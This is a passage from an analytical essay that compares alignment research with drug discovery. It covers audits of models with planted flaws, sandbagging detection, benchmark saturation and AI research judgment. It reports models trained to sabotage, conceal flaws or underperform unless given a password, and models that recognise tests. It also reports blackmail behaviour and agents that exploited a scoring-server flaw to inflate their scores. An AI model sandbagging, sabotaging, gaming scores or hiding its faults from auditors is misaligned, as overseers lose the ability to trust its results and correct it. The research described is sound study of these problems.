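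Even if no model could recognise a test, results from today's systems might not hold for later ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people. Such models are often easy to catch because they write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive.

### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can test an audit by deliberately training a flaw into a model and checking whether the audit finds it. Toxicologists validate their tests in a similar way. Scannell and colleagues describe an industry consortium whose standards require laboratory models of the liver to distinguish drugs known to injure people's livers from related drugs that are less toxic.

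*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such exercise. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. One version flattered users, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

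An AI agent questioned each target model and submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as successful if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. How the target was trained mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

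Every model in the collection had a planted flaw, so these rates can't measure how often the agent would accuse a sound model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included sound models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* and found that false accusations were a serious problem. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

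A second team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which of five models were sandbagging. It classified one correctly, wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging and missing one of the two that were. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. The study included too few models to estimate a general detection rate, and people trying to fool the auditors had created the models' flaws.

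Auditors did much better when nobody had hidden the flaw. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for a human researcher, who used them to identify all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left these findings out when it summarised thousands of transcripts.

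An audit's success also depends on whether the model reveals its bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender or age in a set of models. For an auditing agent that could only talk to the models, success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. An audit may therefore work well on models that explain their reasoning and badly on one that reaches the same biased answer without explaining it.

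#### Inspecting the network

Looking inside the network could help with models that don't disclose their faults, and it has no good equivalent in a patient. So far the gains are uneven. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that read or altered internal activity helped the agent on the easiest models, but on average made it slightly worse on those trained more strongly not to confess. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly flagged one model that was sandbagging but also flagged some that weren't.

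Inspecting a model's internals can still reveal something that its behaviour doesn't. According to Anthropic, such analysis indicates that when Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, it is aware that they are transgressive. This helps researchers distinguish a misunderstanding from a willingness to break rules, which may need different remedies.

#### What a planted flaw can stand for

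Detection rates vary too much for a single figure to describe how good audits are. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent found a planted hidden goal 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The rate also depends on how the flaw was planted, how much it was concealed and whether a human reader was involved, and nobody knows which combination most resembles a flaw that arises by accident.

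Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that natural flaws would be harder to find than planted ones, because narrow training leaves compact traces that inspection can pick up. Taylor and colleagues think the flaws they planted may be harder to find than accidental ones in some respects, since a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it in writing. The detection rate for realistic flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the published rates.

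Cancer research had the same difficulty with its models. For decades, researchers tested cell-killing drugs on cancer cells that multiply quickly in a dish or in a mouse. According to Scannell and colleagues, the resulting drugs worked well in some rare, fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but had only limited use in most others. The tests were valid only for a small range of cancers. Planted flaws may likewise be a good guide only to flaws that arise from similar training. Cancer researchers discovered the limits of their tests by treating patients with many kinds of cancer. To discover the limits of theirs, alignment researchers would need a varied collection of serious flaws that nobody planted, which they don't have.

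### Monitoring models in use

People who use a released model are the target population, and what happens to them is the real outcome. When Anthropic audited OpenAI's models in 2025, it was somewhat reassured that they had already been in use for some time, which made further major surprises less likely. If a model flatters its users too much, they notice, and the company can retrain it. For failures like this, monitoring a released model provides most of what a clinical trial does, usually faster and with far more cases.

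Having more cases also helps with rare failures. If a failure hasn't occurred in n independent uses, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the trial can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. A million uses of a model without a failure can rule out rates above about 3 in a million, provided that someone would have noticed the failure. But these limits apply only to the kinds of use in the sample. A million answers to ordinary questions provide little evidence about what a model would do with control of a company's computer network.

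Companies can limit the harm by first releasing a model to a few users or with few permissions, much as early trials restrict a drug to small groups and low doses. This is sensible, but it removes the opportunities whose effect on the model researchers want to study. Doctors can still learn something about a large dose from a small one, because the body doesn't choose when to react. A model that was scheming, which means covertly pursuing an objective of its own, might behave well until the restrictions were lifted.

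### Adding up evidence that shares a weakness

No substitute is enough alone, so developers combine them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this creates a further problem, because the uncertainties in different pieces of evidence are correlated. They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how models form their characters, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them may be unsound.

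An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose reviewers start with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent results would multiply the odds in the model's favour by 1,024 and cut the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose that, after reading the papers, the reviewers still see a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, about fifty times as high. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce that chance.

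Automation could easily produce this kind of evidence, since agents copied from one model share its training and blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent pick a few key papers, which would make the correlations easier to follow. But reviewers would then have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

Drug regulators have less need to decide how far twenty mouse studies with the same flaw should count towards approval, because a large trial in patients can outweigh all of them. In alignment, developers have to base their decision on the indirect evidence.

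### What a team can't learn without a trial

The formula for positive predictive value shows how much depends on a test's predictive validity (ρ). Suppose that 1% of candidate methods are good and a team selects the top-scoring 1 in 10,000. About 6% of the selected methods are good if ρ is 0.2, and about 52% are if ρ is 0.6. The selected methods' scores are equally impressive in both cases, so the team can't tell from the scores which case it is in.

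A drug company in this position could put ten of its selected candidates through trials. It would expect about five successes if ρ were 0.6 and fewer than one if ρ were 0.2. The chance of at least three successes would be about 96% in the first case and 2% in the second. The company could therefore nearly always learn from ten trials whether to trust its screen, although the trials would be expensive and take years. An alignment team that adopts ten methods for preventing some rare and severe failure has no such count of successes.

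Without it, the team also can't tell whether more agents would help. Testing ten times as many methods would raise the share of good ones from 52% to 67% if ρ is 0.6, and from 6% to 7% if it is 0.2. Paying for the extra experiments is reasonable in the first case, but in the second almost any improvement in the test would be a better use of the money.

Comparing one proxy with another can leave wide uncertainty about how well the first tracks the outcome that matters. Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.6 with an audit, and the audit correlates at 0.5 with that outcome. The benchmark's correlation with the outcome could still lie anywhere between −0.39 and 0.99, depending on whether the two tests agree because they detect the same real property or because they make the same mistake. If the benchmark and the outcome are related only through what the audit measures, the correlation is 0.3.

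Scannell could plot Eroom's law, the fall in new drugs per dollar, only because the FDA decides what counts as a new drug. No organisation certifies that an alignment method works on the systems that matter. Researchers can count papers, experiments and benchmark gains, but a drug company that counted only its screening hits would have seen its productivity rise sharply in the 1990s. The alignment measures could likewise all rise while real progress per dollar fell eighty-fold. For the same reason, nobody can use a productivity curve to prove that such a decline has begun.

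### How much better off drug researchers are

Drug trials don't always measure what patients care about either. Many use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure that stands in for the outcome. Companies can win approval for a diabetes drug by showing that it lowers blood sugar, without waiting to see whether it prevents heart attacks. Surrogates can be badly misleading. Doctors used to give some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. In 1989 a trial comparing these drugs with a placebo found that two of them increased deaths.

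Medicine also relies on proxies, even late in the process. But it can eventually detect a bad proxy by counting deaths, though the delay can be long and people may die in the meantime.

Pharmaceutical companies also seldom know the predictive validity of the tests they use. Scannell and colleagues compare predictive validity to dark matter, because it seems to explain a great deal and "largely defeats direct measurement". Companies may wait decades to learn whether a test was good. Many projects stop for reasons unrelated to the test, and companies have little incentive to investigate their failures. A scientist choosing a mouse model today may know little more about its predictive validity than an alignment researcher knows about a benchmark's.

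The drug industry does, however, have records of past successes and failures. Scannell and colleagues cite a study of about 10,000 drugs, grouped by how they work and which disease they treat. In some groups, such as one type of acid-reducing drug for duodenal ulcers, every candidate succeeded, while in others every candidate failed. Researchers can compare the tests that selected the successful drugs with those that selected the failures. Scannell and colleagues suggest using one part of the historical data to design a way to rate tests, then trying it on another part. Alignment research has too few known successes and failures to do this.

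Some of these records could be created artificially. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. Carlsmith suggests inserting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and checking whether people can find them with an AI's help. Such exercises would measure how well a way of checking research works on problems with known answers, but it would still be unclear how far the results carry over to problems without known answers.

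#### Copying and rerunning

AI researchers can copy a model exactly, train one copy, leave the other alone and give both the same thousand situations. Doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, and patients differ, so clinical trials need large groups to average out the differences. Carlsmith considers empirical alignment research unusually well placed because researchers have such direct access to a model's behaviour and internals and can run experiments at computer speed.

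In the work on blackmail, the successful advice examples came from a process with several steps, in one of which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour on the test rose from about 1% to 19%. A drug company would need another clinical study to learn as much about one ingredient of a treatment.

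Training a model to copy correct answers can also repair a flaw that nobody has detected. In the sandbagging study, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every underperforming model. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training as a precaution, even though it was unreliable for detecting sandbagging because it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. They caution that deliberately planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

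Repeating a test reduces random error but not systematic error. If half of the variation in a test's scores is noise, averaging over many runs can raise ρ from 0.4 to about 0.57. But when scores are misleading because the model recognises the test, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading result.

### Which kinds of alignment work need a trial most

Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual research by how the work can be checked, not by the skill it requires. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it would not count as conceptual research here because other scientists could test its predictions. Some empirical work can be checked by whether a clear metric improves. In other empirical work, which Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers interpret experiments and test the predictions that follow.

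For common, visible failures, such as flattery or refusing harmless requests, alignment researchers are probably better off than drug researchers. They can run quick experiments using metrics, and then soon learn from users whether the behavior actually improved. Training on a metric can still raise the score without fixing the behavior, as happened with blackmail, but separate tests and ordinary use should reveal this while the harm is still tolerable. For these failures, the lack of a formal trial is little reason to apply the warning from drug discovery.

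Most experimental work on hidden or rare failures more closely resembles preclinical drug research. Researchers can learn a great deal about the models they test, often faster and more rigorously than a biologist can with mice. The weak step is generalizing from those results to flaws that nobody planted and to more capable models. The warning from drug discovery applies here with some force, because agents can run many more experiments without making that step any safer. Varied tests, realistic scenarios and better planted flaws could all strengthen the inference, and each needs only the models that researchers already have.

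Conceptual alignment research is harder to check than drug discovery. It includes identifying threats that don't exist yet, defining what it would mean for a system to be aligned, and arguing that a proposed method will still work on a system far more capable than any now available. A failed trial eventually exposes a drug company's mistaken theory, but people may go on believing a mistaken argument about future AI until that AI exists. Carlsmith rates humanity's record of evaluating conceptual work as much weaker than its record in the experimental sciences, and cites the persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics.

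How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work the field needs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts without major conceptual advances, mainly through more of the current kind of experimental work. Those systems could then help with the conceptual problems. But Carlsmith accepts that the safety case for such a system, the argument that it is safe enough to use, would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. So even a purely experimental research programme would end in a judgment that nobody can test before acting on it.

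## Do alignment problems run out as easy drug targets are said to have done?

Research can become less productive even if nobody's judgment gets worse, because researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first. According to the "low-hanging fruit" explanation of Eroom's law, earlier companies found the easy drugs and left the harder ones to their successors. If this explanation is right, alignment research should become less productive in the same way only if it is also running out of easy problems.

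### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have made a similar argument about research in general. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared growth in various industries with the number of researchers who produced it:

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

The growth rate can be that of crop yields, chip density or a whole economy's productivity. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Asterisk magazine article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes the paper's conclusion, puts the fall in chip researchers' productivity at about 7% a year. Yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

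Under Eroom's law, the number of new drugs per dollar of research falls by 7.4% a year, which is similar to the decline for chips. The rates are similar because Bloom and colleagues treat a constant percentage improvement as constant output, so a team gets no extra credit for doubling a much larger number of transistors. An essay published by the OECD illustrates the dispute over this choice with US corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields grew, that annual gain shrank from 1.5% to about 1%. Ideas were getting harder to find if progress is measured in percentages, but not if it is measured in bushels. Drug research became less productive by either measure, because the number of drugs per dollar fell.

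Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Growth depends not only on good ideas but also on regulation, competition and whether firms manage to use the ideas. They therefore counted patents across all US firms, and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, rose as well. Firms whose patents grew faster also tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The decline was in the part of growth that patents don't explain.

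Patent counts are less convincing for drugs. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and Scannell and colleagues note that a company can patent a compound with relatively little evidence that it will help patients. Drug patents per dollar could rise for the same reason that screening hits did. But the general objection does apply to Eroom's law, because the number of drugs per dollar also depends on the size of trials and the strictness of regulators. A fall in that number therefore doesn't prove that good drugs became harder to find.

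### Did drug companies run out of targets?

Drug companies have left most possible targets alone. *Disease coverage of human genome-wide association studies and pharmaceutical research and development* (Gordillo-Marañón, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) lists 4,729 human genes whose proteins a drug could plausibly act on. Approved drugs act on 755 of these (16%), and about 74% have no drug even in development. Only 612 of 11,158 listed diseases have an approved drug anywhere in the world, though the disease list is slightly too long because it includes broad categories as well as the diseases within them.

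Companies also seem to search narrowly. In *The clinical trials puzzle*, Vasan, Gysi and Barabási (2023) examined the records of 356,403 trials and found that over 96% focused on targets that earlier trials had tested. Trials had covered 22% of druggable proteins, by the paper's broader definition, and at the current pace it would take 170 years to cover them all. The odds of attracting a new drug are about eight times as high for a protein that ten drugs already target as for a protein that has none. Untried proteins were slightly more likely to attract a drug if they interacted with heavily studied ones.

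An untried target may be a bad one. If companies pick the best targets first, they could use up most of the good ones while three-quarters of the list remains untried. It can also be sensible for companies to crowd onto the same targets, because an approved drug is good evidence that acting on its target helps patients. The counts therefore rule out only the crudest version of depletion, in which companies have tried nearly everything.

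Another of Scannell and Bosley's objections is that people underestimate how difficult the great discoveries were. For example, the first effective drug treatment for cancer began with the observation that mustard gas reduced people's white blood cells, which led to an encouraging result in a leukaemia patient in 1942. The landmark cancer drugs trastuzumab and imatinib, approved in 1998 and 2001, barely survived battles for institutional support. Their promise, which seems obvious now, was not obvious to the people deciding whether to fund them.

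Scannell and Bosley also warn that the explanation can be circular. Often the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that companies find fewer of them per dollar, which is what needs explaining. To avoid this, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on output. For invention in general, Fort and colleagues cite a 2009 study by the economist Benjamin Jones, which found that as knowledge grows, inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams. For drugs, the closest equivalent is that companies have shifted their projects towards diseases with lower success rates.

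### How good disease models wear themselves out

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the industry ran short of good disease models. A model with high predictive validity helps a company find a good drug, which succeeds in trials and becomes widely prescribed. Once the drug's patent expires, companies have little reason to develop another for that disease, so they stop using the model. A poor model doesn't lead to a good enough drug, so the disease remains a problem and researchers keep using the model because they have nothing better.

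Models of stomach acid secretion led to two classes of safe and effective drugs, and companies then had little commercial use for the models. Cancer research kept its poor models much longer. The US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells from 1955, and moved to 60 lines of human cancer cells in 1985. Yet cancer drugs had the highest trial failure rate of any major disease area between 2000 and 2015.

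Suppose companies use five disease models with predictive validities (ρ) of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the best two lead to cures and fall out of use, the average drops from 0.5 to 0.4, although no model got worse and nobody made a bad decision. In the earlier example of a large screen, a drop of that size cancelled an eighty-fold increase in throughput.

This is still a kind of depletion, but researchers can remedy it by building new disease models, whereas they can't add easy targets to the human body. The hepatitis C replicon, for example, made a class of drugs practical to develop. Scannell and Bosley think the main limit on productivity may be how fast researchers create valid models.

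Their explanation also becomes circular, like the one it replaces, if the only sign of a poor model is that its drugs fail. A simulation in their paper suggests a partial check, because models that predicted outcomes well also tended to give more consistent results when the simulated experiment was repeated. If companies have abandoned the best models, results from the rest should be harder to reproduce. Many biomedical results are hard to reproduce, though small samples and professional bias could also explain that.

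### Do alignment problems come in a fixed supply?

Drug researchers study the human body, which hardly changes, while AI developers keep replacing the systems that alignment researchers study. A new model can fail in ways that an older one couldn't. For example, Anthropic's agents extracted correct answers from a scoring server, which a chatbot without tools couldn't have done. Newer models have also tended to recognise more often when they are being tested.

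An old problem can also return in a different form. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did well on Anthropic's blackmail test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations. It is therefore doubtful that alignment research is using up a fixed stock of problems, although a few examples can't establish how quickly new failures appear or whether researchers fix them faster than they appear.

Easy problems can still run out within a single generation of models. In August, for example, Anthropic's agents came close to perfect benchmark scores for one failure but made much less progress on sycophancy. Once agents have fixed the easy failures, their progress should slow until a new model brings more easy failures to fix.

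Failures may also share causes, which could explain why Anthropic's training on ethical advice reduced other misbehaviour as well as blackmail. If a hundred failures have only five underlying causes, researchers could run out of problems by fixing those five.

### Do past successes make new methods less valuable?

A new drug has to beat good, cheap existing drugs. An alignment method faces less of this competition because developers can often combine it with earlier methods. Anthropic's week-long runs suggest that improving one kind of safety seldom undermines another, although the model may refuse more harmless requests.

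Past success makes further progress harder to detect. If a method halves a model's rate of misbehavior from 20% to 10%, researchers need roughly 200 test conversations with each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They need about 2,300 if the rate falls from 2% to 1%. Clinical trials grew for a similar reason, but a test conversation costs far less than a patient in a trial. The cost of larger tests could matter for failures that only appear after a model has worked for days, but for most failures it is a weak reason to expect falling returns.

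### When benchmarks stop distinguishing models

The loss of good measures is more likely to carry over to alignment research. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the best models are indistinguishable but score well below that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated. Human-level scores alone don't make a benchmark saturated, since it may still show which model is better.

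According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, 29 of the 60 widely used benchmarks in one study were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. The highly saturated share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks therefore lose much of their usefulness within two years, and age alone doesn't explain saturation.

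These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, so they don't show how quickly safety tests saturate. But Anthropic's blackmail test did saturate, and could no longer be used to tell which of two kinds of training was better. A high score on a saturated maths benchmark at least suggests that models can solve its problems, whereas a near-perfect safety score may mean that developers fixed the failure, trained too closely on the test, or built a model that recognises the test.

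Saturation lowers a test's predictive validity even if its questions stay the same. Suppose methods' true scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, random noise adds a standard deviation of 5, and the true scores correlate at 0.6 with behaviour in real use. The noisy scores then have a predictive validity of about 0.54. If all the methods improve until their true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the predictive validity falls to about 0.22.

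If experiments are easy to repeat, averaging 25 independent runs would reduce the noise from 5 points to 1 and restore a predictive validity of 0.54, as long as the true scores still track real behaviour as well as before. But more runs can't reveal a difference between methods if they all get every question right.

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers usually build a harder one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that this is difficult to do fast enough to keep up with the best models, because new tasks take time and money to create and check. It also looks for other ways to learn about models' abilities once accuracy no longer distinguishes them, but finds that these can fail when new models work in a fundamentally different way. Progress in alignment may therefore be limited by how fast people can create valid tests, as Scannell and Bosley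 propose for drugs.

Drug companies usually have no further use for an abandoned disease model, but AI developers can still run a saturated safety test on every new model to check that an old failure hasn't returned. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly describes saturated benchmarks as coarse filters that are less reliable for ranking the best models. Researchers do lose guidance on what to improve next, and the remaining failures are increasingly ones that nobody knows how to measure.

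### A hundred problems

A shortage of tests can look like a shortage of easy problems. Suppose alignment research begins with 100 equally difficult problems, and researchers have a good test for 80 of them and none for the other 20. Agents solve ten problems a month, but only ones that have a test.

The agents solve 80 problems in eight months and none after that, because they lack tests for the last 20. With those tests, they could solve the 20 in two months. If spending stays constant, output per dollar falls to zero in the ninth month, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the easy problems had run out.

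The table shows how the result changes if, from the start, a separate team creates a test for one of those 20 problems each month.

| Problems agents can solve per month | New tests per month | Output falls after | All 100 solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 months | Never |
| 10 | 1 | About 9 months | 20 months |
| 20 | 1 | About 4 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 2 | No fall before the end | 10 months |

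Doubling the agents' speed makes output fall sooner but doesn't shorten the total time, whereas doubling the supply of new tests halves it. This result assumes that agents can't make any progress without a test. If they could solve some of the problems that have no test by reasoning or luck, output would fall less sharply.

### Why new problems may be worse than none

If new models keep bringing new failures, alignment researchers will always have some easy problems to solve. That helps maintain their output per dollar, but it may be worse for safety than a fixed set of problems, which researchers could eventually finish solving.

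In the invented example, suppose agents have solved the first 80 problems and nobody is creating new tests. A new model then arrives every six months with 20 new problems, half of which researchers can measure. After two years and four new models, agents have solved another 40 problems and their yearly output looks steady. But the number of unsolved problems that nobody can measure has tripled from 20 to 60, which a productivity measure based on solved problems would not show.

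Old solutions may also stop working. Imatinib usually works against chronic myelogenous leukaemia while the cancer cells are genetically similar, but it stops working once they become more varied. An alignment method that works on one model might fail on a more capable one, so researchers would have to solve the same problem again. New failures are likely to do more harm as developers give models more control over important systems.

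This argument is weaker if solutions carry over from one model to the next. Some of the methods that Anthropic's agents found also helped larger models, which suggests that researchers don't have to start again with each model. If they can fix the causes that many failures share, each new model might bring fewer problems than the last. The number and severity of unsolved problems would then be a better measure of progress than the number of problems solved per dollar.

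### Telling the explanations apart

AI developers could test these explanations by keeping a shared record of alignment failures. For each failure, they would note when and in which model they first saw it, whether a good test for it existed, how much work it took to fix, and whether it recurred in a later model. If returns to research effort fell, each explanation would predict a different pattern in the record.

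| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Easy problems are running out | Failures take longer to fix even when researchers have a good test |
| Past success has reduced the value of new methods | New methods work well on an untreated model but add little to one that already has the existing methods |
| Good measures are running out | Failures with a good test are as quick to fix as before, but a growing share of unsolved failures has none |

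Several of these could happen together, but experiments can help to separate them. Developers can keep an old model unchanged and have today's agents fix its failures and a new model's, choosing failures with equally good tests. If the new model's failures take longer to fix, the problems have become harder. Drug researchers can't make a similar comparison by repeating the drug searches of the 1950s with modern equipment.

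Researchers can also watch what happens after someone creates the first test for a failure. If several fixes quickly follow, as drugs followed the hepatitis C replicon, that would suggest the lack of a test had been holding back progress.

An apparent rise in new failures may only reflect better audits, which find more problems. To check, developers should also run each new audit on their older models. If the older models fail it too, the problem is not new.

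## Can AI improve research judgment as well as execution?

A screening robot can't detect that its assay measures the wrong thing, so it keeps running the test until a scientist notices. An AI agent can read how a benchmark works, compare it with the behaviour researchers care about, and point out that the two don't match. AI might therefore improve judgment in alignment research, which screening robots couldn't do in drug discovery, as well as make experiments cheaper. Evidence about whether it is doing so has to come from studying AI, not from the history of drug discovery.

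Research judgment covers several skills, and AI may be good at some and bad at others. A team trying to stop a chatbot from flattering its users would need at least four:

- choosing between proposals, such as collecting new training data or studying the network's internals;
- predicting an experiment's result, such as how far the new data will lower the flattery score;
- telling whether a measure captures the concern, such as whether the score reflects flattery or merely counts compliments;
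- weighing a body of evidence, such as whether a dozen imperfect studies justify releasing the model.

### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why new attacks still work on deployed models that score well on prompt-injection benchmarks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each proposal, four of them gave scores alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

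At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

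The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Guessing could explain the other models' scores, and Fable 5 did only slightly better than that. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together these figures imply that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The published scores cover only models available by August 2026, so newer ones such as Opus 5.5 may do better.

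The benchmark counts an answer as correct if it matches a researcher's preference, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. If researchers are all equally accurate and make mistakes independently, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time, and a perfect judge would also score about 87%. But if the researchers share a mistaken belief about what works, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and a model that avoided the mistake would be marked wrong.

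Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Careful reading can fix both problems. In another 23%, they disagreed on factual predictions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which only an experiment could settle. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which even an experiment might not settle.

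Citations are a much larger source of human verdicts on papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to pick the one with more citations. This training raised an open 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 70% to 83%, and the model did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 reached 82% without this training.

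These results show that models can learn what a scientific community will take up. But a flawed benchmark can also attract many citations if everyone uses it, and a model trained on citations would rate it highly. In the 1990s, a model trained on citations in drug research would probably have rated high-throughput screening highly.

Choosing ideas well also matters less when experiments are quick. In Anthropic's August experiments, agents did no better starting from human researchers' ideas than from their own, presumably because half an hour of training was enough to expose a bad idea. If a test takes weeks on a large model, a bad choice wastes much more time and compute.

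### Predicting an experiment's result

Models' predictions of results are easier to assess, because running the experiment gives the answer. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. Five models predicted the new score for each change before the researchers ran it.

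Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual results. If results follow a bell curve, the idea it ranks first should deliver on average about 70% of the best idea's advantage over an average one, compared with 36% for the weakest model's first choice. All five models underestimated large effects, so they may be worst at spotting the occasional idea that helps a lot. The task may also have been easier than real research, because the models wrote half of the ideas to lower the score.

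Records of earlier experiments greatly improve a model's predictions of which research changes will help. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, each with its own model, data and measure of success. In five of the settings, they asked Claude Opus 5 to rank untested changes by how much each would help. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual rankings. When it could read records of other experiments from the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77. Records from other settings also helped, but less.

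In one setting, the weakest of 13 models made better rankings with the records than the strongest made without them. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference by comparison. When agents chose 24 experiments over several rounds, starting with records from the same setting raised their best gain by about 16%.

Automating execution could also improve judgment. If agents record thousands of experiments, including the failures, a model can learn from those records which experiments to run next. DNA sequencing eventually helped drug companies choose targets in a similar way. But the genetic evidence came from people, while most alignment experiments end in a benchmark score, so a model that learns from their records becomes better at predicting that score. In the decision model's terms, Opus 5.5's predictive validity of 0.7 is for the proxy and doesn't measure how well the proxy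 predicts the outcome that matters.

The best models already beat human experts at designing a series of experiments, which takes more than predicting single results. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best expert on each of eight tasks. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months.

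The models achieved their results mostly by combining known techniques. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. But the human experts' submissions didn't either, so this is little evidence about whether people would be more original on such tasks.

### Telling whether a measure captures the concern

No published benchmark directly tests whether a model can tell if a measure captures what researchers care about. In March 2026, Africa, who counts this skill as part of formalization, called the quantitative evidence on it "thin" and asked readers to suggest good benchmarks.

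In the closest test, Jaffe and Sherburn varied four of their tasks by telling the models that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, so the models had to devise their own way of checking progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's efficiency would have fallen less.

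The models' substitutes for the missing score are more informative. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data as a test, which often predicted the hidden score badly. Opus 5.0 often took the more sensible approach of looking for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. This suggests newer models are better at building measures. But in these tasks the models only had to approximate a correct measure that already existed, and an alignment researcher who wants to measure honesty has no such measure to approximate.

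Agents are already good at noticing when they can raise a score without achieving what it is meant to measure. For example, some agents found a flaw that let them extract answers from Anthropic's scoring server. A person might have reported the flaw, but the agents had no reason to, and they used it to raise their scores.

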